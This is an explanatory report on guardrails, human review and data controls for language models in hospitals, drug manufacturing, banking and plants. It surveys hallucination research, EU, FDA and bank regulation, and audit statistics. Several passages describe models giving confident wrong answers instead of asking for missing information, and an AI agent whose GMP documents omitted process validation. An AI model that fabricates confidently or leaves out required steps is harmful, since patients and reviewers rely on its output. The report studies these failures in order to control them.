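# Guardrails, human review and data controls for language models in high-trust sectors

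## How language models produce output and where the controls sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Hospitals, drug makers, banks, law firms and plant operators want to use LLMs for critical work, meaning work in which a wrong output can directly harm people, product quality, money or legal rights. This is difficult because an LLM can respond differently to the same request, and some of its output is wrong.

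Organisations have three controls on language models. A guardrail is an automatic check outside the model that blocks, changes or flags an input, an output or an action. Human review, or human-in-the-loop oversight, means a person checks the output before it takes effect. Control of data and software means someone decides, checks and records which training data, documents, model version and settings the output depends on, and stops them from changing unnoticed. Managers sometimes use "guardrail" more loosely. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*, for example, applies the word to company oversight of suppliers, staff and system architecture. The narrower technical sense is the relevant one for a single output.

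### From prompt to text

An LLM processes its input text, called the prompt, as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 1,300 tokens for 1,000 English words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a model continuing the fragment "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the fragment, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", this time giving "the" 0.77. These steps repeat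 until the text is complete.

Everything the model has already written becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different random choice at the fifth word can change the rest of the page. If a letter names the wrong drug early on, the dose and schedule that follow will tend to fit that drug.

Engineers usually add the randomness on purpose, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which makes the output close to deterministic (the same every time for the same input), though some variation can remain even at fixed settings. A low temperature doesn't make the output more accurate, because the model will reliably produce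 a false token if it is the most probable one.

### Why a wrong answer can look like a right one

Nothing in this loop tests whether a sentence is true. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) observes that a database returns nothing when it has no matching record, whereas an LLM returns text even when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

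Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain these falsehoods statistically. A model can learn spelling and grammar as patterns because they recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January,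 all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

Later stages of training reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so a model that always answers outscores a more careful one. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

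Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of it across all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. In a hospital, abstention still leaves work for staff. If a model leaves the medication list in a discharge letter blank, someone has to write it.

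The wording of a wrong answer usually doesn't reveal that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key name or subject removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but wording was still a weak signal of error, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These were short quiz questions, half of them deliberately incomplete, so the error rates are a poor guide to those in discharge letters, though the weak link between wording and accuracy is more likely to carry over.

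Asking a model how sure it is helps only somewhat in spotting wrong answers. In tests that included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but that their confidence in wrong answers was often still high. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers to questions for which they held the right answer, 9% to 43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. By contrast, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Software can use this imperfect signal, but a doctor who reads the finished letter sees only the text.

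### One request, from start to finish

An article in ACM Queue argues that these behaviours have no simple fix because they are fundamental to how the models work. It recommends adding filters, fact-checking and human review to the system around the model. A hospital letter shows where each of these controls would go.

An imaginary hospital drafts 100,000 discharge letters a year with an LLM, and 2% of the drafts, or 2,000, contain a harmful medication error. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system. A discharge letter tells the patient and the family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to take from now on. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives a real example of what can go wrong. The physician's instructions told a patient to stop atenolol because metoprolol had replaced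 it. One model's version mentioned the new metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol. A patient who followed that version might take both drugs, each of which slows the heart.

**The prompt and the documents.** When a doctor asks for a draft, the software builds a prompt from standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and material from the patient's record. Many systems also use retrieval, which means they look up documents and give them to the model to answer from. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that retrieves patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 staff used it. Retrieved documents give the model a better basis for its answer than what it learned in training, but Sharpton and colleagues warn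 that a model can still misread them.

Data and software controls belong at this point and at the model itself. They are meant to keep wrong or outdated material out of the prompt and ensure that the hospital is using the system it tested. The hospital may control only some of this. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a drafting tool in a Dutch academic hospital where the record-system vendor chose and maintained the model. The researchers could not replace the model, and the vendor kept the wording of the prompt secret. Laboratory results reached the model only if someone had written them into the clinical notes.

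The model produces a draft through the sampling loop, and a guardrail checks the draft before anyone reads it. For a letter, the natural choice is a grounding check, which tests whether the supplied documents support each statement. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the reference documents support three of an answer's four claims, giving a score of 0.75. If the deployer has set the threshold at 0.85, the check flags the answer for review. A higher threshold would catch more wrong drafts but also stop more correct ones, so someone has to decide which mistake does more harm.

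Some guardrails check content less closely. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that guardrails have to run on every use, so they tend to be fast checks that need little computing, such as word filters, which pass harmful advice as long as it contains no forbidden word. All three work for an AI governance company and have an interest in making this point. But they are right about medication lists, because a word filter can't tell whether "10 mg" or "100 mg" is the correct dose.

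A doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The doctor's job is to catch errors that can't be found from the record alone, such as a missed change of treatment that the team agreed at the bedside but nobody wrote down. In the live version of the Dutch tool, clinicians must review and edit the text. They may still miss errors, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it (automation bias). Once the doctor signs, the letter goes out and any remaining errors reach the patient.

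### Four kinds of output

The terms "high-trust", "regulated" and "mission-critical" overlap but differ in meaning. Work is high-trust when people act on it without being able to check it themselves. It is regulated when a public authority sets rules for how an organisation does it and can inspect and penalise that organisation. It is mission-critical when a failure stops the organisation's essential operations or puts people in danger.

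A legal brief is mainly high-trust work because the judge relies on the lawyer's signature as assurance that the cited cases exist. But the opposing side also reads the brief, so an invented case has a fair chance of being caught before judgment. A bank's credit memo, which gives the reasons for making or refusing a loan, is regulated work. A mistake in it can cost the bank money or deny a customer credit, though there are usually days in which someone could notice it.

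A medicine's batch record documents how the manufacturer made one batch, and the manufacturer relies on it when deciding whether to release that batch for sale. A false entry can lead to a defective batch reaching thousands of patients, who cannot tell by looking at a tablet that it is defective.

A control command in a plant can open a valve or change a pump's speed. Nobody reads it first, and it may take effect in a fraction of a second. In this setting, CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean functional safety, the physical safety of people and property around the controlled process. They say LLM applications typically run in a plant's business networks. The layers that run the equipment more often use predictive models, which estimate things like equipment wear from sensor data.

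### Three rates

Judging a control requires three numbers, each with a different denominator. In the hypothetical hospital, a draft is "wrong" if it contains a harmful medication error and correct otherwise.

| Rate | Definition | Denominator in the hospital | One percentage point equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of wrong outputs that a control lets through | 2,000 wrong drafts | 20 wrong drafts let through |
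| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that a control flags or blocks | 98,000 correct drafts | 980 correct drafts flagged |
| Residual error rate | Share of all outputs that are still wrong after every control has acted | 100,000 letters | 1,000 wrong letters |

With no controls, the residual error rate is 2%. Suppose a single control misses half of the wrong drafts and staff correctly repair every draft it catches. The residual error rate falls to 1%, or 1,000 letters. A supplier could truthfully advertise that control as "99% of letters safe", even though it misses half of the wrong drafts. Correct drafts are so numerous that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the control would flag 4,900 of them, more than twice the number of wrong drafts in the whole year.

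All three rates depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of those written by GPT-4, now well out of date, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant clinical information. But only three of all the errors in the study scored 4 or more on a seven-point harm scale, where 4 means potential permanent harm.

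### Whether variable output is admissible at all

Some people argue that systems with variable output should not be put to critical uses, whatever safeguards surround them. Engineers can test a conventional controller to learn how it will behave in service, because the same inputs will give the same result. An LLM that answered correctly in the test may answer differently next week, so a passed test proves less. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that engineers cannot locate and patch an LLM's errors as they would a software bug. The European Union's draft Annex 22, on AI in the manufacture of medicines, takes a similar position on critical uses. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* quotes Marcus Fowler, head of the security company Darktrace Federal. He reads the agencies' guidance as urging caution about safety decisions that rely first on an LLM, because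 such models are unpredictable and hard to explain.

People vary too. Two doctors will write different letters about the same patient, and the same doctor will write a worse letter at the end of a night shift. Hospitals have long managed this variation with training, checklists, countersignatures and audits. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, physicians' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning averaged 1.38 errors each, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for a DeepSeek model. Most of the gap came from omissions; physicians put fabricated details into their records about as often as the models did. Mehri and colleagues had pairs of clinicians rate 292 letters by physicians and 292 by the older GPT-4o, without knowing which were which. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' letters and 85.3% of GPT-4o's.

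Part of the disagreement comes from treating variation and error as one problem. The Dutch hospital ran its model at temperature 0, and neither rater trusted 3.1% of the letters. Sadi and colleagues also used temperature 0, and 39.1% of the answers to their fully worded questions were wrong. Variation can also be harmless, as when ten letters differ in phrasing but give the same correct medication list. A hospital has to keep the rate of harmful errors low, and repeatability matters mainly because it makes that rate easier to measure and hold steady.

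LLMs also differ from people in ways that weaken the comparison. One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, whereas a flaw in the model can affect all 100,000 letters. A doctor who is unsure of a dose can ring the ward, but when Sadi and colleagues removed information that a question needed, their models asked for it or declined to answer in only about a third of cases and answered in the rest. Procedures that work for human error may therefore work less well on an LLM's errors, and a hospital has to measure how well they work before relying on them. The comparison gives very little support for a valve command that takes effect before anyone can read it, since human variation is tolerable mainly because colleagues review each other's work.

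## What sector rules accept as a control

Regulators disagree about whether critical work should use models whose output varies. European medicines inspectors have proposed keeping LLMs out of such work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drug makers draft documents with AI, provided that someone from the company's quality unit reviews and clears them. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their main guidance on models. An organisation should find out which kind of rule applies before it pays for guardrails or reviewers, because better controls won't help if the rule bars the use.

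### How to tell a bar from a condition

The scope clause, usually on the first page, lists the systems and work a rule covers. Excluding a system can have opposite effects in different rules. The EU's draft Annex 22 excludes LLMs and adds that drug makers should not use them in critical applications. US bank guidance of April 2026 also excludes generative AI, but only because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks may still use it, but they have to choose their own controls.

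The legal force of a text matters as much as its scope. A statute is binding, inspectors can hold a company to a guideline, and a draft may still change. The verbs help indicate a text's force. "Shall" in an EU law creates a duty, "should" in a manufacturing guideline describes what inspectors expect, and "may" or "could" in a framework for bank examiners leaves the bank a choice.

Many rules name the person or department that must approve a document but don't mention AI. The duty to approve stays the same when software writes the draft. Courts have relied on such duties to sanction lawyers who filed citations that an LLM had invented. An organisation under this kind of rule can choose its own controls, but whoever signs the document is responsible for any errors the controls miss.

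### The EU's draft Annex 22

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules are meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine meets the same standard. The EU published a draft annex on AI to these rules in July 2025. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The FDA and the British medicines regulator were observers. The annex would also affect manufacturers outside Europe, because any that export to the EU must follow its GMP rules.

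PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are deterministic and static (they don't keep learning from new data during use), and it excludes generative AI and LLMs by name.

An LLM with fixed weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) is static in this sense, so the exclusion is based on determinism. Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't exempt an LLM, because the exclusion applies whatever its settings.

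The draft allows LLMs for non-critical work, provided that staff with adequate qualifications and training are always responsible for checking that the output suits its intended use. Manufacturers "may" then consider the other clauses where they apply.

Whether a use counts as critical therefore depends largely on the word "direct", which the draft does not define. Suppose an LLM summarises the deviations (departures from the approved process) in a batch record, and a qualified person corrects and signs the summary. The manufacturer could argue that the use is non-critical because the model affects quality only through that person. An inspector could reply that an error the person misses directly affects the decision to release the batch. Until the final text clarifies this, a manufacturer would be wise to write down its reasoning before it starts using the tool.

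The remaining clauses formally apply only to the models that the draft allows. They are still relevant to LLM users, since a future rule for LLMs would probably start from the same list. Some take work to meet but pose no special difficulty. A manufacturer can describe the intended use in detail, divide the inputs into subgroups, set its acceptance criteria before testing, and assemble test cases that cover both rare and common situations.

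#### Monitoring the reviewer and knowing the baseline

Clause 3.3 covers models that advise a human decision-maker. If the manufacturer has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records and may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and on how well it tested the model.

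Drapeau reads these two clauses as requiring a manufacturer to prove more about its reviewers when it can prove less about its model. He suggests testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact. An LLM user can meet clause 3.3 this way, though it takes far more than collecting signatures. The clause still doesn't permit LLMs in critical work, because the scope clause excludes them.

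Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well the old process performed. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. This problem is not specific to LLMs, and a manufacturer can fix it by counting errors in past records.

Once the baseline exists, an LLM may fail the comparison, as GPT-5.1 would have in the study of acute-poisoning records described earlier, where it made more errors than the physicians. The clause as written applies the standard to the model itself. A manufacturer might object that a person will correct the model's draft, so the fair comparison is between the old process and the corrected result.

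#### Clauses that depend on the supplier

Clause 6 of the draft requires manufacturers to keep test data apart from the data used to develop the model. It calls for access controls, logs of who opened the test data and no copies outside the controlled store. Staff who have seen the test data should not help to train the model, or should do so only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen it. A company that buys an LLM usually can't inspect the supplier's training data, so it can't show that the test data was kept apart from it. The training data may already contain the test cases or near copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

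Drapeau calls independence "unprovable" for such models, which is a slight overstatement. The clause lets a manufacturer collect its test data after training has finished. A company could test an LLM on records written after the supplier's stated training date, as long as the supplier hasn't since trained on that company's data. This solution is usable but partial, because new records can still closely resemble old ones and each new version of the model would need a new test set.

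Clause 10 puts the tested model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control, which means nobody may alter an approved system until someone has assessed whether it needs testing again. It also calls for measures to detect unauthorised changes and for regular monitoring of the model's performance and inputs. Many LLMs run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters at any time, and the manufacturer may not notice. A contract that requires fixed versions and advance notice of changes helps, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep that model unchanged.

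#### Clauses that depend on the technology

Two other clauses are harder to satisfy by contract because they assume that a model gives a meaningful account of its decisions. Clause 8 asks manufacturers to record which features of the data led to a classification and to check that those features are relevant. The draft suggests techniques such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a result. If a camera system rejects a vial, for example, a heat map can show whether it reacted to a crack or a reflection. An LLM can write a plausible explanation of its answer, but Drapeau notes that the explanation is just more output and may not describe what produced the answer.

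Under Clause 9, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, and the manufacturer should consider having the model mark a result "undecided" when the score is very low. For a model that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject", engineers can choose a threshold by comparing the scores with known results.

Free text is much harder, because a deviation report contains many statements and the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true. Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, as the tests described earlier showed. An LLM that only sorts complaints into fixed categories fits the clause better, and a manufacturer could check its scores the same way as the vial inspector's.

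### The dispute over Annex 22

Drug makers argue for a more flexible rule by pointing to variable processes they already use. A cell-based potency assay, for example, measures a drug's strength by its effect on living cells, and its results naturally vary. Companies manage this by defining how well the assay must perform, setting acceptance criteria, monitoring the results and allowing only qualified staff to run it. They argue that regulators should likewise assess whether a manufacturer has kept the risk of a particular use of software low enough, rather than whether the software repeats its output word for word.

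Drapeau illustrates the argument with a media fill, a test of a sterile filling line. The company replaces the medicine with a medium in which microbes would grow, and its usual operators carry out their usual tasks. The equipment and the people pass or fail together. He proposes that companies approve LLM use in the same way, for one person using one version of one system on one defined task. If a company changed any of these, it would have to reassess the approval.

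This is a good way to measure performance, but Drapeau acknowledges that the analogy has a weakness. Operators on a filling line can watch the process they carry out, whereas the reviewer of an LLM's report sees only the finished text. Drapeau also lists other differences between an LLM and an assay, including training data that the company can't inspect and changes that the supplier controls. Those differences give regulators a reason to ask for more evidence, but they don't show that every critical use is impossible to control.

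The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which closed in October 2025, gathered comments on the draft and on revised rules for documentation and computerised systems. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second.

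EMA put several open questions to the experts. It asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations and fabricated data, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It asked how much human oversight a manufacturer still needs with guardrails in place, and how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and at what point the effort of controlling the risk becomes disproportionate.

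Drapeau infers from the workshop that EMA is seriously considering a change, and says this is his own reading. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. EMA describes guardrails as part of a "proposed risk-based approach", but it also says it is still considering the consultation results, and a regulator could use the same workshop to justify keeping the bar.

As of 11 August 2026, the draft was still the latest published text, and the EU's GMP guide contained no final version. Under their work plan, the inspectors aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. A manufacturer planning a critical use should therefore check the current guide and, to be safe, assume the July 2025 exclusion applies until a new text replaces it.

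### The FDA's letter to Purolea

An enforcement case shows that the FDA has taken a different approach. In October 2025, it inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a separate passage on the inappropriate use of AI.

The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had produced product specifications, procedures and master production records, which define what a drug should contain and how workers should make it. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents properly. It cited a regulation that makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality.

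Inspectors also found that Purolea had shipped drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended product. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent had never said so.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the FDA's letter of 2 April 2026. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA applied an existing duty to AI output and didn't bar the tool or ask for any guardrail.

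AI was only one of the company's problems. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a careful manufacturer whose reviewer missed a subtle error.

The case also shows that the review the FDA demands works only if the quality unit has the expertise that Purolea apparently hoped to get from the software. A reviewer can find a wrong limit by reading a specification, but won't notice that a set of AI-written procedures omits a requirement, such as process validation, without already knowing the law.

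### Banks

US bank regulators exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answering) from their guidance on model risk, describing them in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

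Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools remain subject to general risk-management expectations for banks. The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

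A bank that wants an LLM to draft credit memos can still borrow from the guidance. One principle is "effective challenge", or criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need it sooner, the guidance recommends telling users about its limitations and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. Under the guidance, banks should also examine a supplier's product even when the supplier keeps the code or data secret. All of this applies to an LLM, although comparing predictions with real outcomes is harder when the output is prose.

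The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating those systems. The framework uses "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order, for the technologies that regulators previously called AI. OCC staff prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

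Under the OCC's framework, the consequences of failure matter more than the sophistication of the technology. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in but doesn't approve each output beforehand. The choice between them may depend on the possible harm, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can reverse a mistake. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but banks can learn from it what examiners are likely to ask about.

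#### Why financial regulators doubt human review

By early 2026, banks and other firms were reporting problems with human-in-the-loop oversight. Industry participants told the Bank of England that generative and agentic systems were straining established methods of validation and control (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*).

In May, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, expressed similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports their warning that human oversight of individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as institutions would have done before generative AI.

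Volume explains much of the concern. Suppose an AI agent handles 50,000 payments a day and a person needs one minute to check each one. The bank would need more than 100 people checking payments eight hours a day, and by the end of a shift many would be approving them without much thought.

In a speech on 29 June reported by Computer Weekly, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators hadn't designed their frameworks for autonomous agents and that a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". The pace of change adds to the difficulty. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024.

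The FSB's proposals still include human oversight. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, covering governance, the development and use of AI systems, and cyber and supplier risks. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among the topics. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents the recommendations as a response to the limits of human review at scale.

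The FSB's practices are not an international standard, and the FSB says it doesn't intend them to be prescriptive. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported their release in October.

These doubts apply less to slow work. A loan officer can take several days to read a credit memo properly, and a drug maker's quality unit has far fewer specifications to approve than a bank has payments to process. That difference helps explain why the FDA demanded clearance of every AI output in the same spring that financial regulators called such checks inadequate.

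Holding a named executive accountable for the whole process doesn't itself detect wrong payments, but it gives that executive a reason to pay for controls that do.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose the Act lists, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness, sorting emergency patients by urgency or helping judges interpret facts and law. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

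Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

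A provider could largely meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a training module and an on-screen warning, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still overlook a wrong dose. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Clause 3.3 of the draft Annex 22 comes closer, since it treats the reviewer's performance as something to monitor.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how companies should comply, how regulators will enforce the duty or who the overseer should be. The Act does leave the choice of overseer to the organisation, but she overstates the gap in enforcement, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. She also observes that some companies have dismissed senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise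 the software that replaced them. These contractors may well have the competence the Act requires, but it is less certain that they have the authority to stop a system.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. It sets no figure, but the provider must state the system's accuracy level and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

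Consistent performance is also a looser requirement than identical output. An LLM that words its answers differently each time could meet the Act's requirement if its error rate stays steady, so the Act has no equivalent of the determinism test in Annex 22. The declared accuracy may not apply to a buyer's own cases, because the provider may have tested the system on very different ones.

Organisations have more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

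### The sectors compared

| Rule | What it bars | What it requires | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, EU: draft Annex 22 (PIC/S) | LLMs in critical applications | In non-critical work, qualified staff make sure that outputs suit their intended use | The manufacturer and the staff responsible for the output |
| Medicines, US: Purolea letter (FDA) | No AI tool as such | The quality unit reviews and clears AI output used for GMP work | The manufacturer, through its quality unit |
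| Banks, US: 2026 guidance and examiner framework (Federal Reserve, OCC) | Nothing | No binding duty specific to generative AI; general risk management still applies | The bank |
| Finance, international: sound practices (Financial Stability Board) | Nothing | Nothing binding; the practices cover governance, human oversight and supplier risk | The institution, with its board and senior management as the main audience |
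| High-risk uses, EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Nothing on grounds of variable output | A system that people can oversee, with a declared level of accuracy | The provider for design; the deployer for choosing competent overseers |

Most of this table doesn't apply to the imaginary hospital that drafts discharge letters. GMP rules cover making medicines, not a doctor's instructions for taking them. The EU AI Act doesn't list drafting discharge letters as a high-risk use, although the tool would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Otherwise the hospital, much like a law firm, is free to use the model, and the doctor who signs the letter is responsible for it. None of the rules in the table limits how many of the hospital's 2,000 wrong drafts may reach patients, so it has to set that limit itself.

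## Setting a tolerable error rate and showing that it is met

To set its limit, an organisation has to decide which errors count as harmful, how much damage each does, how many outputs the system will produce in a year and how many harmful ones are acceptable. If the imaginary hospital accepts ten harmful letters out of 100,000 a year, its tolerable error rate is 1 in 10,000. The model gets 2,000 drafts wrong, so the controls together have to stop at least 1,990 of them.

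### Turning "safe enough" into a number

The definition of a harmful error has to be precise enough that two auditors reading the same letter would agree. The hospital could count a letter as harmful if a patient who followed it would take a wrong drug or dose, miss a drug they need, or keep taking one the doctors stopped. This definition includes omissions, such as the missing atenolol instruction, but not clumsy wording.

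Some letters with harmful mistakes hurt nobody, because a pharmacist or family doctor notices the mistake. If they caught four in five, ten such letters a year would affect about two patients. The hospital should rely on this only if it has counted how many of these mistakes they catch.

Some errors need their own, stricter limit. Arthritis patients who are prescribed methotrexate take it once a week, and a letter that tells them to take it daily can kill them. If the hospital tolerates one such letter in ten years, the limit for that error is one in a million letters.

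The tolerable error rate also depends on volume. If a quick drafting tool leads the hospital to send 200,000 letters a year, the same error rate produces twenty harmful letters, and the hospital must halve the rate to stay at ten. The limit of ten is a judgement about acceptable harm and cannot be calculated.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right unit for an error rate depends on the system's job. A rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls a dangerous process, while a probability of failure on demand suits one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system. A rate per document is the natural choice for letters and credit memos.

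### The zero-failure rule

An audit that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below some figure, which depends on the size of the audit.

If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance that n letters in a row contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 30,000, this chance is about 5%, and it is even smaller at higher error rates. So if auditors check 30,000 letters and find no harmful errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives n ≈ 3/p, the zero-failure rule.

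If the auditors find one error, the hospital needs about 47,000 letters to support the same claim, and about 63,000 if they find two. Before the audit starts, it should set the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. Otherwise staff can keep adding letters until the figures happen to look good, which gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

The test often rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 letters without an error. Even a system with a tenth of the maximum error rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

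The rule also depends on assumptions that a hospital can easily break. The test letters must resemble those in normal use, with the same mix of wards and patients. Running 3,000 cases ten times each doesn't count as 30,000 trials. Errors must occur independently, but one outdated drug list could cause errors in 200 letters in a week. The test cases must not have been in the model's training data.

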